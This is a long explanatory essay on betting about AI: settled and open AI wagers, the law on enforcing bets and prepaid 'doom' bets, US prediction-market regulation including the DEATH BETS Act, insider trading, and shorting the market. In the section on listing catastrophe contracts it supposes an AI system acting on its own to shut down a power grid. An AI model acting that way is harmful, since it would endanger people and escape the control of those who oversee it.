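When someone wins a bet on AI, the loser usually still has the money and must choose whether to pay. Few losers have faced that choice. Ten of the thirteen bets listed earlier are still open. In an eleventh, on a crash in the AI market, Marcus Abramovitch has asked Remmelt Ellen for his $5,000, although the bet runs until the end of 2026. Only two, both from 2022, have a settled result.

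### The AI bets that have ended

In one of these, Barnett and Besiroglu conceded years before they had to, and Nathan Helm-Burger confirmed that both had paid him. He accepted Barnett's early concession but wanted to be able to reverse the payment if events went the other way. In the other, Vitor lost $100 to Scott Alexander, too small a debt to test anyone's honesty.

Daniel Litt, the mathematician who had raised concerns about one of Marcus and Brundage's tasks, also conceded a bet, in August 2026. He had made it with Besiroglu in March 2025. Litt would pay $750 if, by 2030, AI could write number theory papers on its own that he judged as good as those in the 2025 *Annals of Mathematics*, a top journal. Otherwise Besiroglu would pay $250. Besiroglu, who had lost in 2023 by betting against fast progress, was now betting on it. According to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math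 skills*, Litt conceded when OpenAI announced new results on several long-standing problems. He didn't think AI had met the condition yet, but expected it to do so very soon.

All three men conceded early, though they could have waited years in the hope of winning, and Litt was the judge of his own bet. But people who bet in public under their own names probably care more than most about looking honest, and none of the three owed more than about $1,000.

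These cases are too few to estimate a default rate. If 30% of losers refused to pay, two losers picked at random would still both pay 49% of the time. The losers in these cases had also bet against rapid progress, and they had no reason to spend the money before the world ended. The first repayment on the three prepaid bets is due in January 2028.

The oldest famous bet on AI dates from 1968, when David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, bet the AI researchers John McCarthy and Donald Michie that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. Two more researchers joined McCarthy and Michie, and the total rose to £1,250. Levy won the deciding match in Toronto in 1978, beating the program Chess 4.7 by 3½ to 1½, so the researchers lost because they had expected too much of AI. Histories of computer chess treat the bet as won and focus more on the games than on the money.

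### Caplan's midterm exams

Caplan's early AI bet with Barnett isn't due until January 2029, but Barnett has already paid his share. Caplan (2023), in *AI Bet!*, published the terms after ChatGPT scored 31 out of 100, a D, on his labor economics midterm:

- Caplan gives his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett chooses, and the AI takes each exam once.
- Caplan grades the answers as he would a student's. Barnett wins if the AI gets an A or A− on at least five exams.
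- If Barnett thinks an exam was flawed or Caplan graded it unfairly, he can appeal to Alex Tabarrok, who may replace it with an older exam.
- If Tabarrok excludes more than four exams, the bet is off and Barnett gets his money back.

Barnett paid Caplan $500 in January 2023, so Caplan runs no risk of Barnett defaulting, while Barnett has to trust Caplan for six years. If either of them dies or becomes unable to take part, Caplan's side keeps the $500. The terms say that Caplan owes Barnett $500 if the AI passes, but don't say that he also returns the prepayment. Presumably he must, since otherwise Barnett would only get his own money back if he won.

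On that reading, Barnett paid $500 up front for a chance of receiving $1,000. At 5% interest, $500 grows to about $670 in six years, so he needed more than a 67% chance of winning to expect a profit, compared with 50% if each man had kept his stake until the bet was settled. Paying early removed the risk that Barnett would default, but it was expensive for him.

The bet soon looked bad for Caplan. After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a reader ran the same midterm on it. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan, who would have to pay if he lost, gave it a 73, which would have been the fourth-highest score in the class. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett graded his own run of the exam less generously and gave it a 66, still above the 60 needed for an A.

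Caplan then gave GPT-4 a midterm from a new course, so the model could not have seen earlier exams from it. GPT-4 got the highest score in the class, as Caplan (2023) reported in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*. By that July, Caplan expected to lose but had not conceded, and an A on one or two exams doesn't guarantee a win. An AI with an independent 80% chance of an A on each exam would get at least five As on six exams only about 66% of the time, compared with 89% of the time if its chance on each exam were 90%.

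By Barnett's count, Caplan had won 24 bets in a row when the two made theirs, so he had never had to pay. Since 2020, forecasters have been predicting the answer to Metaculus' *When will Bryan Caplan first announce that he lost a bet?* (2020). Barnett's security is therefore the harm Caplan would do to his own reputation by refusing to pay. Caplan is a professor who wrote an oath about paying promptly, and he would look ridiculous if he kept $1,000 that belonged to someone else.

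Caplan's opponents seem to feel the same pressure. In Econlib's *I Lose a Bet with Bryan Caplan*, the loser noticed that a 2011 bet must have ended and wondered why Caplan hadn't written to claim his winnings. He considered Caplan too honorable to hide a loss. Caplan had won, but thought the bet had another year to run.

### A flat Earth, a warmer one and a million-dollar bitcoin

Some losers outside AI have behaved much worse. In 1870, John Hampden, who believed the Earth was flat, offered £500 to anyone who could show that the surface of a body of water was curved. The naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace accepted. Each man deposited £500 with John Henry Walsh, the editor of a sporting newspaper, who would judge the result and pay the winner.

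Wallace set up markers at equal heights above the water along six miles of a straight canal in eastern England. The middle marker appeared higher than the far one through a telescope at one end, as it should on a round Earth. Walsh ruled for Wallace and paid him. Hampden had demanded his deposit back before Walsh paid it out, and he sued. In 1876 the court ruled that the wager was void, so Walsh should have returned Hampden's £500. Hampden also libeled Wallace for years and went to prison for it. Wallace wrote in his autobiography that the affair brought him fifteen years of worry and lost him several hundred pounds.

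James Annan clearly won his climate bet against the solar physicists Galina Mashnich and Vladimir Bashkirtsev. The years 2012 to 2017 were warmer than 1998 to 2003, so the physicists owed him $10,000. Later accounts report that they did not pay. If so, Annan had little leverage over them. He would have had to pursue a modest debt in Siberia, where both worked, and the people whose respect they wanted may never have heard of the bet.

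Balaji Srinivasan, a technology investor, readily paid a much larger debt. In March 2023, he bet $1 million against one bitcoin, then worth about $26,000, that bitcoin would reach $1 million within 90 days. He conceded about six weeks early, with the price still under $30,000, and paid out $1.5 million to his opponent, a charity and bitcoin developers.

Srinivasan said he had burned the money to warn people about inflation. His $1 million would have bought about 38 bitcoins, a far better investment if he was right. A critic in the discussion of *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* called Srinivasan's bet an extreme example of one that loses money on average but brings publicity. Someone who bets for publicity has a strong reason to pay, because refusing would ruin that publicity.

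### From void to enforceable

Hampden got his money back because of the Gaming Act 1845, which made wagers void in England and barred winners from suing to collect. Escrow gave Wallace little protection, because a loser could reclaim his deposit if he changed his mind quickly enough.

Parliament later reversed the rule. Section 335 of the Gambling Act 2005, which took effect in Great Britain in 2007, provides: "The fact that a contract relates to gambling shall not prevent its enforcement." Other rules that make contracts unlawful still apply. A winner must also show that there was a contract, with clear enough terms and an intention to be legally bound, which two friends who bet over dinner may not have had. An English court would also normally respect a clause that makes an agreement binding in honor only, so a claim on the growth bet could fail because the bet is described in its terms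 as an honor commitment.

Many American states still make wagers void. New York's General Obligations Law, in section 5-401, covers bets on "any lot, chance, casualty, or unknown or contingent event whatever", which is broad enough to include the arrival of AGI or the end of the world. Under section 5-419, anyone who has paid or deposited a stake can sue to recover it from the winner or the stakeholder, even if the stakeholder has already paid it out.

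Under such a rule, an optimist who had prepaid $100 in return for $200 later might be able to sue to recover the $100, but not to collect the $200. Most AI bets, including Yudkowsky's for $200, are also too small to justify a lawsuit anywhere.

### A debtor who expects the world to end

Because the law offers so little help, the optimist in a prepaid bet depends mainly on the pessimist's honesty and reputation. Reputation may be weak security when the debtor doesn't expect to need it for long. In the discussion of the bet between Grilo and Colbourn, one commenter claimed that betting on doom could be good only for people who planned to spend all their money before the debt was due. Colbourn replied that spending it all would be good only for an "immoral sociopath" who didn't care about the disgrace of not paying. Another commenter, Sasha, disagreed, asking why Colbourn should care about a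 couple of years of disgrace if he thought the world would probably end within four years. Sasha added that if the money might help prevent extinction, it would be "crazy not to just spend it" and deal with the embarrassment in the unlikely event that everyone survived.

Suppose a pessimist who owes €20,000 would pay €50,000 to avoid the shame of defaulting. They would suffer that shame only if the world survives. If they put the chance of doom at 60%, avoiding the risk of shame is worth €20,000 to them, equal to the benefit of spending the money now. At 90%, it is worth only €5,000, and a purely calculating debtor would spend the money and default.

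Colbourn told Sasha that he put the chance of doom at about 60%. He said he would reject this way of thinking even above 90%, because people sacrificing the common good for short-term gain had created the danger. Elsewhere in the discussion, he said that he valued his public reputation more than the sums he was betting, though he couldn't expect strangers to take his word for it.

His moral argument is better than the one about reputation. Even if his reputation is worth more than €20,000 to him, it might still not be enough to make him pay once he discounts it for the chance of doom. Someone who thinks defaulting is wrong doesn't apply that discount, but an optimist has to judge whether the pessimist really believes this, and calculation can't help much with that.

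Grilo was confident that Colbourn would pay because he expected the world to look about as dangerous at the end of 2027 as it did in 2024, leaving Colbourn no more desperate. But Colbourn was already worried enough in 2024 to pay a high price for money to give PauseAI. If he is equally worried in January 2028, giving €20,000 to the cause may still seem more urgent to him than repaying a debt. Colbourn's altruistic motive also reassured Grilo, but Sasha thought the same motive could justify a default.

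### The house in Manchester

Colbourn tried to offer more than his word, and he and Grilo discussed using a house he owned in Manchester, England, as collateral. A company rented the house out to short-term guests for him, and he had already failed to get a mortgage on it. He estimated that his net worth in 2027 would be between $500,000 and $100 million if AI hadn't upended everything.

A commenter named Jason raised several legal difficulties. A court might refuse to enforce the agreement as gambling. Even if the court didn't refuse, the agreement might break the rules on mortgage lending, or the implied interest rate, close to 15% a year on Colbourn's standard offer, might count as usury. The two men would also have to follow the formalities for a loan secured on land, which protect borrowers and tell later lenders whose claims come before theirs. Even then, the lender's claim might be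 worthless until Colbourn chose to sell, because the law in many places makes it hard to force people out of their main home.

Jason also suggested a way to avoid calling the arrangement a bet. Colbourn could sign an ordinary promissory note, an unconditional promise to repay a fixed sum on a fixed date, and secure it with a mortgage. The note wouldn't need a clause about extinction, because nobody would be left to perform the contract if humanity died out.

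These objections are weaker in England than in much of the United States. The Gambling Act removes the objection to wagers, and Parliament repealed the old limits on interest in 1854, although courts can still change credit terms that are unfair to an individual. Mortgage regulation is aimed mainly at people who lend as a business against a borrower's own home, and Colbourn did not live in the property. The two men would still have needed a properly witnessed deed and an entry at the Land Registry, and a solicitor's fees would have taken a noticeable share of Grilo's profit.

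Calling the bet a loan would replace one legal problem with another in New York, which caps interest on most private loans to individuals at 16% a year and voids loans above the cap. The return on Grilo's bet was about 21%.

Colbourn's own doubts about a contract secured on the house came from someone who had consulted a lawyer, but he didn't give the lawyer's reasons. He considered two other kinds of security:

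- **Escrow.** Both sides would need to trust whoever held the money, and it would be tied up for years. Colbourn preferred to keep his wealth in cryptocurrency, which complicated matters.
- **A smart contract.** This is a program on a blockchain that holds cryptocurrency and releases it when certain conditions are met. Its value could collapse before the due date, so Colbourn would have to lock up far more than he owed. To guarantee €20,000 after a 60% fall in price, he would need to deposit €50,000.

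In the end Grilo sent the €10,000 without any of them. Caplan, who lent Colbourn much less in 2026, mentioned no security either.

### A gift with a condition

Another of Colbourn's creditors, a forum user, tried to make his promise enforceable by making it a conditional gift instead of a bet. *Legal template for conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers* (bruce, 2025) described the arrangement in March 2025. The user gave $5,000 to PauseAI US, a charity Colbourn chose. Colbourn "separately" promised to give the user, or a charity the user picked, $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, both adjusted for inflation. He owes each payment only if more than a billion biological humans are alive at the time.

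The word "separately" matters because a deed is a formal document that can make a promise binding in English law even when the person making it gets nothing in return. Without one, a promise to make a gift is usually unenforceable. A court in a state that voids wagers could still treat the arrangement, whatever its form, as two people exchanging money over an uncertain event. The post doesn't guarantee that the template would hold up in court. One reader offered $2,500 on the same terms and said he regarded it as a trade of donations rather than a wager.

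The condition would be easy to prove, because if a court is sitting to hear the case, a billion people are almost certainly still alive. Under the threshold, though, Colbourn would owe nothing after a war or plague that killed seven-eighths of humanity but left him and his creditor alive.

Colbourn promised $7,500 for $5,000, which is less than double the money, but he owes the first instalment so soon that the implied interest rate is about 21% a year, close to the rate in his bet with Grilo. Paying in instalments also reduces the donor's risk. If Colbourn makes the first payment and defaults on the second, the donor has still recovered 62.5% of the original gift.

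His known repayments, before inflation, are now spread over three and a half years:

| Due | Creditor | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | bruce | $3,125 |
| January 2028 | bruce | $4,375 |
| January 2028 | Grilo | €20,000 |
| January 2030 | Caplan | $500 |

It isn't clear whether Colbourn made the July 2026 payment. If he did, it would give later creditors the first sign of how he treats such debts. The schedule also gives him a reason to pay, since he has offered to bet up to $250,000 in total and a default would make new lenders hard to find. That incentive will be weaker in 2030, when he may want no more bets.

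### Paying before anyone has lost

The foundation behind Long Bets takes both stakes as donations at the start, so nobody has to collect from a loser years later. Because neither bettor can win money, the arrangement looks much less like gambling than a private wager does. American bettors may also be able to claim a tax deduction for their donations.

The best-known payout came from a bet Warren Buffett made in 2008 with the asset manager Protégé Partners. Buffett bet that over ten years a fund tracking the American stock market would beat a selection of hedge funds. Each side put about $320,000 into government bonds, which together were due to grow to $1 million. They later moved the money into shares of Buffett's company, and when he won, Girls Inc. of Omaha received about $2.2 million.

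The foundation has also held Kurzweil's and Kapor's stakes since 2002, so neither man will have to pay when their bet on the Turing test ends, even if he disputes the result. The two men depend instead on the foundation surviving and choosing the right winner.

This solution is nearly useless to someone who expects a catastrophe. A prepaid bet gives the pessimist money to spend beforehand, whereas Long Bets takes the pessimist's money at the start and never pays it out if the catastrophe comes. Long Bets works for disputes about capabilities, where both bettors expect to be around for the result and are happy for a charity to get the money. Marcus and Brundage adopted part of this arrangement. They kept their stakes but pledged to make their donations whoever wins, so neither can save money by denying that he lost.

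## Rules on real-money markets that list AI questions

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts that pay if a stated event happens. Like Long Bets, it collects both stakes up front, but it also matches strangers with each other and pays the winners in cash. The best-known are Kalshi, which the US government regulates as a financial exchange, and Polymarket, whose main site runs on a blockchain outside the United States. People trade AI questions on both, mostly about which company is ahead and rarely about danger.

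### What an exchange solves

An event contract costs between 1 and 99 cents and pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, as City Journal's *The Coming Supreme Court Showdown Over Prediction Markets* explains. Suppose a contract on explosive growth trades at 20 cents. One person pays 20 cents for "yes," another pays 80 cents for "no," and the exchange holds the dollar. When the outcome is clear, the exchange gives the dollar to the winner under rules it published in advance. A price of 20 cents equals odds of 4:1, so MacAskill could have copied his bet with Moll by buying 50,000 contracts for $10,000.

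Buyers don't need to know who is on the other side or trust them to pay. But they have to accept the exchange's wording, and they can lose on a technicality just as private bettors can.

Waiting costs more on an exchange than in most private bets, because both sides hand over their money at the start. MacAskill and Moll can keep theirs invested until 2033. Suppose a pessimist with credence *p* in an event buys "yes" at a price of *q* dollars from an optimist with credence *o*. The exchange pays no interest, and either trader could earn a yearly return *r* elsewhere for the *T* years until the contract ends. The pessimist does better by trading if *p* > *q*(1 + *r*)^*T*, and the optimist does if 1 − *o* > (1 − *q*)(1 + *r*)^*T*. Adding the two conditions gives

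*p* − *o* > (1 + *r*)^*T* − 1.

Whatever the contract's price, the two traders' probabilities must differ by more than the return a dollar would have earned elsewhere before the contract ends. At 5% a year, a difference of half a percentage point is enough for a contract that ends in a month, but one that ends in nine years needs a difference of more than 55 points. A pessimist who assigns a probability of 35% and an optimist who assigns 5% could trade only if the contract ended within about five years.

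Kalshi has paid interest on open positions since 2024, which reduces how far the market price must be from a trader's own estimate to make a long-term bet worthwhile. Traders can also sell before a contract resolves. Someone who buys at 5 cents and sells at 15 after a frightening accident triples their money without waiting for a catastrophe. But buyers of a contract that pays out on human extinction can profit only by reselling it to someone else, because nobody would be alive to spend the payout.

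An exchange can't offer a prepaid bet, because it prevents default by refusing to lend. If it hosted Colbourn's bet with Grilo, Colbourn would have to deposit the full €20,000 at the start, leaving him with less to spend than if he had never bet.

### The AI questions people trade

Most of the familiar AI questions on Kalshi and Polymarket fall into four groups:

- **Model rankings.** Which company will have the top model at the end of the month? The usual judge is a leaderboard on which people compare the answers of two unnamed models.
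- **Releases.** Will a company release a particular model by a given date?
- **Claims of AGI.** Both exchanges have listed questions on whether OpenAI will announce that it has achieved AGI, with deadlines several months to several years away.
- **Legislation.** Polymarket has listed a question on whether the United States will enact an AI safety law by the end of a given year.

None of these contracts pays out because AI has harmed someone. Only the one on legislation has much to do with risk, and a government could pass a safety law whether or not the danger was real. A contract on whether OpenAI announces AGI depends on what the company chooses to say. It could announce AGI early to impress investors, or build it and say nothing.

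The leaderboard can adjust its scores for the length and formatting of answers, and this can change which company ranks first. The exchange therefore has to specify in advance whether a market on the rankings uses the adjusted scores.

In August 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* put trading on AI questions at about $20 million for the month, which would come to $240 million over a year. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees registered American prediction markets, reported more than $25 billion in trading on them in 2025 in its proposal *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026). The comparison is rough because some of the AI trading took place offshore. Volume also overstates how much people have at risk, since a contract that changes hands five times counts five times.

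Sports typically make up at least 80% of weekly trading, according to WYSO's *New Jersey asks Supreme Court to resolve fight over Kalshi's future* (2026). Traders who bet on a football game can bet again the next week, whereas a contract on AI in 2035 would tie up their money for years. Exchanges therefore have a commercial reason to prefer questions that resolve quickly, even where the law would allow longer ones.

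### Could an exchange list an AI catastrophe?

An American exchange can usually list a new contract without asking permission. As the legal scholar Vladeck explains in *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*, the exchange certifies to the CFTC that the contract is lawful, and trading continues unless the agency acts.

The CFTC's power to act comes from a special rule that Congress added to the Commodity Exchange Act in 2010, section 5c(c)(5)(C). Under the text that InGame reproduces, the agency may find an event contract contrary to the public interest if it involves:

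- activity that is unlawful under any federal or state law;
- terrorism;
- assassination;
- war;
- gaming; or
- a similar activity that the agency has identified by rule.

CFTC Regulation 40.11 (*Review of event contracts based upon certain excluded commodities*, eCFR) is stricter because it bars exchanges from listing any contract that "involves, relates to, or references" one of the five named subjects, with no separate test of the public interest. If the CFTC suspects a violation, it can begin a 90-day review, during which it must ask the exchange to suspend trading.

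In *KalshiEX LLC v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (2024), Judge Jia Cobb of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia read the statute narrowly, writing that the CFTC may prohibit a contract "if, and only if" it involves a listed activity. She ruled that elections are neither gaming nor illegal, so Kalshi could offer contracts on which party would control Congress. The CFTC dropped its appeal in May 2025.

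The law firm Dechert divides the statutory test into three steps, and an AI catastrophe contract could have problems at the second and third. The first step is whether the contract depends on an event, and a catastrophe is one. The second is whether it involves a listed activity. AI isn't on the list, so a contract on an accidental disaster that broke no law should be allowed. But many of the disasters that people fear would involve a crime. If a terrorist used AI to design a virus, the event would involve terrorism. If an AI system acting on its own shut down a power grid, lawyers could argue about whether anyone had broken the law.

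An exchange could try to exclude such cases by stating that the contract doesn't pay if the cause is terrorism or war. But then the contract "references" terrorism and war, which Regulation 40.11 forbids if read literally. A sensible regulator wouldn't punish an exchange for an exclusion, but a cautious exchange might not take the risk. The exclusion would also force the exchange to decide who or what had caused the disaster, the question that has held up the bet between Rees and Pinker.

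The last step is to decide whether the contract is contrary to the public interest. The factors the CFTC listed in its June 2026 proposal include whether prices would reveal useful information, whether the contract would threaten the integrity of the market, and whether the exchange could administer it. Insurers and governments might find a price for AI-caused damage of $100 billion or more very useful, but a price for extinction would be almost useless because no buyer could collect the payout.

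*CFTC's Prediction Market Plan Under White House Review* (Jarvis, 2026) reported on 23 November that the CFTC had sent a final rule to the White House. Until the agency publishes the rule, exchanges can't be sure how it will treat a contract that is only partly about a listed subject.

### Senators and bets on death

In 2003, politicians ended a similar experiment, the Policy Analysis Market, while the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, was still preparing it. Traders would have forecast political, military and economic conditions in eight Middle Eastern countries. Robin Hanson, who had long argued for such markets, helped design this one.

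On 28 July 2003, Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan held a press conference attacking the Pentagon's Policy Analysis Market as a way of betting on terrorism. They cited examples from its website, including the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat and the overthrow of Jordan's king. The Pentagon canceled the market the next day, before anyone had traded. Robin Hanson, who had helped design it, complained afterward that the market was mostly about broader political trends and that the senators had seized on a few sample questions.

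The senators objected that profiting from death is wrong, however useful the price may be, and that a market might pay someone to cause the event. If a contract that pays $1 after a major cyberattack trades at 2 cents, a hacker who can find enough sellers could buy a million contracts for $20,000, carry out the attack and collect $1 million. DARPA planned to keep stakes small, which limits this danger. A trader could not profit from ending the world, so the second objection applies only to AI disasters that the trader would survive, which are also the only ones on which a contract is worth buying.

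The same objections returned in 2026. Senator Schiff's office (2026) complained that Kalshi had handled $54 million in trading on whether Ali Khamenei would be "out as Supreme Leader" of Iran before pausing the market. The Block's *Senate passes 'Death Bets Act' to ban prediction market contracts* (2026) reports that, after criticism on social media, Polymarket removed a market on whether a nuclear weapon would detonate. That market is the closest parallel to a contract on an AI disaster, and Polymarket closed it because of public anger, without any order from a regulator.

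On 19 November 2026, the Senate passed the DEATH BETS Act, which Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and John Curtis, a Republican, had introduced. It was the first bill on prediction markets to pass either chamber, as Grigera Naón (2026), in *Senate passes first-ever prediction market bill as Democrats turn up heat*, noted. According to Project Euthyna's *Senate passes DEATH BETS Act, banning prediction-market wagers on war* (2026), it would bar registered exchanges from listing two kinds of contract:

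- one that "expressly references" terrorism, assassination, war, American military operations or a similar activity that the CFTC adds by rule;
- one that, when listed, the exchange could reasonably expect to resolve mainly on "the death of an individual".

The original bill, the U.S. Senate's *DEATH BETS Act* (2026), was broader. It would have covered any contract that "could otherwise be construed as correlating closely to an individual's death", which might include one on a pandemic or a hospital computer failure.

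A court would probably apply the ban to a contract that counted deaths from AI, though it isn't obvious that "an individual" covers a million people or all of humanity. Courts generally read singular words in federal statutes as including the plural, and Schiff argued for the bill by attacking a system that would "reward betting on a mass casualty event". A contract on financial damage could fall outside the ban, even if the disaster that caused the damage also killed people.

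The table applies these rules to five possible contracts. The legal answers are judgments, because no court has ruled on any of these contracts.

| Contract | Does Regulation 40.11 bar it? | Would the DEATH BETS Act bar it? | Could a winner collect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's model leads a ranking | No | No | Yes |
| US output per person jumps 15% | No | No | Yes |
| AI causes $100 billion in damage | Possibly, if the cause is a crime, terrorism or war | Probably not | Probably |
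| AI kills a million people | Possibly, for the same reason | Probably | Probably |
| AI kills everyone | Possibly, for the same reason | Probably | No |

The House must pass the bill before the session ends on 3 January 2027, according to This Week in Gambling's *US Senate Passes DEATH BETS Act*. If the House passes it and the president signs it, a later CFTC could not lift the ban on its own. Otherwise, the general restrictions in Regulation 40.11 remain, which the CFTC can change.

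### The states against the exchanges

Even a contract that the CFTC accepts may conflict with state gambling law. Kalshi argues that federal law overrides state law on registered exchanges, and the CFTC agrees. Many states disagree, mainly because Kalshi began offering sports contracts in January 2025 without a state betting license.

By early December 2026, four federal appeals courts had ruled. The Third Circuit sided with Kalshi against New Jersey in April. The Ninth Circuit sided with Nevada in August, the Sixth with Ohio and Tennessee in September, and the Fourth with Maryland in November. On 1 December, the full Sixth Circuit declined to reconsider its panel's decision (Perera 2026, *6th Circ. Leaves Ohio, Tenn. Win Against Kalshi Intact*). New Jersey and two companies that lost in Nevada have asked the Supreme Court to step in, and the other sides' responses are due on 7 December (Protos,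 *Supreme Court to decide tax bill for prediction market operators*).

Vladeck writes that Utah prosecutors charged Kalshi and its two founders with felonies in late October, a day after the CFTC sued to stop the state from enforcing its gambling laws against the company. New York sued Polymarket in September, alleging that it ran an unlicensed gambling business, according to ReadWrite's *Kalshi Prediction Markets Face Appeals Court Split*.

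Much of the argument is about whether an event contract is a "swap", a type of financial contract that the CFTC regulates. The Commodity Exchange Act's definition of a swap includes contracts on events "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". Nearly every event has some such consequence. For example, a team's victory can increase its shirt sales. But National Law Review's *Sixth Circuit Deepens Circuit Split* reports that the Sixth Circuit required the event to be inherently tied to a financial consequence, as a change in interest rates is.

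A contract on American economic output would easily meet that test. A contract on which chatbot people prefer might not, though the winner may gain customers, and a contract on the Turing test seems even less likely to. The court also held that states could enforce their gambling laws even if the contracts were swaps, so even an economic contract isn't necessarily safe from those laws. In the Fourth Circuit, one of the two judges who ruled for Maryland limited his reasoning to sports gambling, and the other thought that sports contracts were not swaps, according to CBS News' *Kalshi loses appeal to prevent Maryland from enforcing state gambling laws*. Neither opinion settles what a state could do about contracts on AI questions.

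Federal law generally bars people without large investments from entering into swaps except on a registered exchange. If the definition of a swap covered every bet on an economic event, two ordinary professors who bet on economic growth might be breaking federal law. This is a reason to doubt that Congress meant the definition to be that broad.

The states' lawsuits put AI questions at risk mainly by threatening the exchanges that list them. Sports made up more than 90% of Kalshi's trades in 2025. If Kalshi lost that business in most states, it would have fewer customers for its other markets and less money to spend on questions that few people trade.

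Britain treats these contracts as bets. The Gambling Act 2005 defines betting to include wagers on whether anything will happen, and a company that matches bettors needs a license from the Gambling Commission. Britain has had betting exchanges since 2000, and they have long taken bets on politics. But a company can't sell the same yes-or-no contracts to the public as investments, because the financial regulator banned such sales of "binary options" in 2019. The European Union's markets regulator restricted binary options in 2018, and national regulators then adopted lasting bans. The EU has no common gambling law, so each country decides which betting sites to allow. In 2024, Polymarket blocked French users from trading after France's gambling regulator began examining it.

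### Traders who already know the answer

Questions about releases and rankings are easy to settle, but they are also the easiest for laboratory employees to answer in advance. An employee who knows that a model will come out on Thursday can buy "yes" at 30 cents and more than triple the money within days. Some employees could change the result by delaying the release.

In February 2026, *Wired* reported that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets, including Polymarket. The company said its policies forbid staff to use such information for personal gain, including on prediction markets. It did not name the employee or describe the trades.

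The American government brought its first case over trading on a company's secrets in these markets that May. Prosecutors and the CFTC accused Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer, of trading on Polymarket with advance knowledge of Google's list of the year's most popular searches. They allege that he risked about $2.7 million and made about $1.2 million, according to Mondaq's *DOJ And CFTC Bring New Insider Trading Cases In Prediction Markets*. The questions were about people such as the pope, not AI, and the accusations remain unproven. The legal theory is that someone who learns a valuable secret through a position of trust commits fraud by trading on it. That theory would also apply to trading on an AI model's secret release date.

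Spagnuolo allegedly lived in Switzerland and traded on an offshore site, so the case may also show how far American regulators can reach. National Law Review's *Keeping Tabs* noted that it was unclear whether breaking a confidentiality policy alone is enough for liability. Google released its search list in a marketing campaign, which made the secret commercially valuable. An unreleased AI model is surely valuable too, but a researcher's private sense that progress is speeding up would be much harder to call a company secret.

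Insiders make prices more accurate, at least for a while. They also take money from other traders, who may leave if they lose too often. Adverse selection is harder to guard against on an exchange than in a private bet, because traders can't ask who is on the other side.

### Play money

Some sites avoid most of these laws by awarding points instead of money. Gambling laws in the United States generally require a prize of value, so they usually don't cover sites whose points can't be exchanged for cash. Manifold, the best-known play-money market, lets users write their own questions and trade in a currency called mana. Its users have created markets on whether AI will wipe out humanity by various dates. Metaculus users enter probabilities and earn points for accuracy instead of trading, so they don't need to find an opponent.

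Markets that use points instead of money can still be accurate. In 2004, Emile Servan-Schreiber and three colleagues compared a play-money market with a real-money one on 208 American football games and found no significant difference in accuracy. In 2006, Earl Rosenbloom and William Notz also found little difference on sports, but real-money markets were significantly more accurate on other subjects. Sports fans follow the news anyway and learn from results every week. Traders on a question about AI in 2035 would have neither advantage, so a cash reward might matter more, though an exchange would have trouble persuading them to wait for it.

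Play money is a weaker test of sincerity than real money. Someone who says that AI has a 35% chance of causing a disaster can bet 1,000 mana on it without giving up anything they could spend elsewhere. Concern for their reputation can partly make up for this, but many users trade under pseudonyms.

Awarding points instead of money doesn't fix the problem with extinction questions either. Forecasters receive a score only if humanity survives, and in that case the lowest probability scores best. A forecaster who believes the chance of extinction is 30% but cares only about points should enter a probability as close to zero as the site allows.

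## The challenge to pessimists to bet against the stock market

A pessimist who can't find a useful contract on a prediction market can still trade stocks, options and bonds. Those markets are much larger, and a trader there doesn't need an opponent with an opinion about AI. Since 2024, Tyler Cowen has pressed AI pessimists to hold investments that would profit from the disaster they predict, although in 2009 he called the demand that bloggers bet on their views a tax upon ideas.

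### Cowen's challenge

When Cowen asks pessimists whether they are "short the market", meaning that they would gain if prices fell, many reply that no trade can pay off if the world ends. He answered in Marginal Revolution's *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024), "But of course you can benefit from pending signs of deterioration in advance." Marginal Revolution's *Effective Altruists and finance theory* (2024) lists ten common replies that he considers "first-order wrong". He tells people who ask why they should have to gamble, for example, "Given your other views, it is hedging not gambling." He added that current prices offer "zero support" for the pessimists' predictions, which he thought should embarrass them whether or not they trade.

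Cowen repeated the challenge in August 2026, in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics*. The writer Tom Chivers had said that betting on falling prices would be a terrible idea because he expected AI to boost the economy enormously, and that it would be pointless in the less likely case where AI kills everyone. Cowen replied that Chivers could keep most of his money in shares and spend 5,000 or 10,000 a year on options that pay out in a crash. If the crash never came, Cowen said, Chivers could regard the cost as insurance he hadn't needed.

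Cowen doesn't count shares in AI companies as evidence of sincerity, because someone can be completely wrong about AI and still earn a normal return on them. "It is your shorts, whether explicit or implicit, that reveal your true soul," he wrote. He suspects that pessimists who won't buy the options sense, deep down, that AI won't turn out so badly.

### What each position pays

A short seller borrows shares, sells them, and later buys them back to return them, making a profit if the price has fallen. The possible loss is unlimited because the price can rise without limit. A put option gives its owner the right to sell shares at a fixed price until a certain date. Cowen recommends "out-of-the-money" puts, whose fixed price is well below the current one. They are cheap and pay only after a steep fall, and the buyer can't lose more than they cost. A pessimist can also borrow for many years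 at a fixed rate or save less for old age.

The results depend on how the catastrophe arrives:

| Position | Sudden catastrophe | Slow catastrophe | Catastrophe after a boom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short sale | No profit, because prices don't fall in time | Profit if prices fall while exchanges still work | Large losses during the boom, perhaps before any fall |
| Put options, renewed yearly | The pessimist loses the cost of every option | Large profit if a crash comes before the options expire | Small yearly losses, then a profit if prices crash in time |
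| Long-term loan | The pessimist spends the money and never repays it | Some benefit, but payments may fall due in hard times | Early spending, and easier repayment if incomes rise |
| Saving less | More spending before the end | More spending early, but less to live on in the crisis | More spending early, but smaller gains from the boom |

Loans and lower saving work best if the world ends suddenly, when short sales and puts are useless. But lenders offer individuals little without collateral, and only people who already save can save less.

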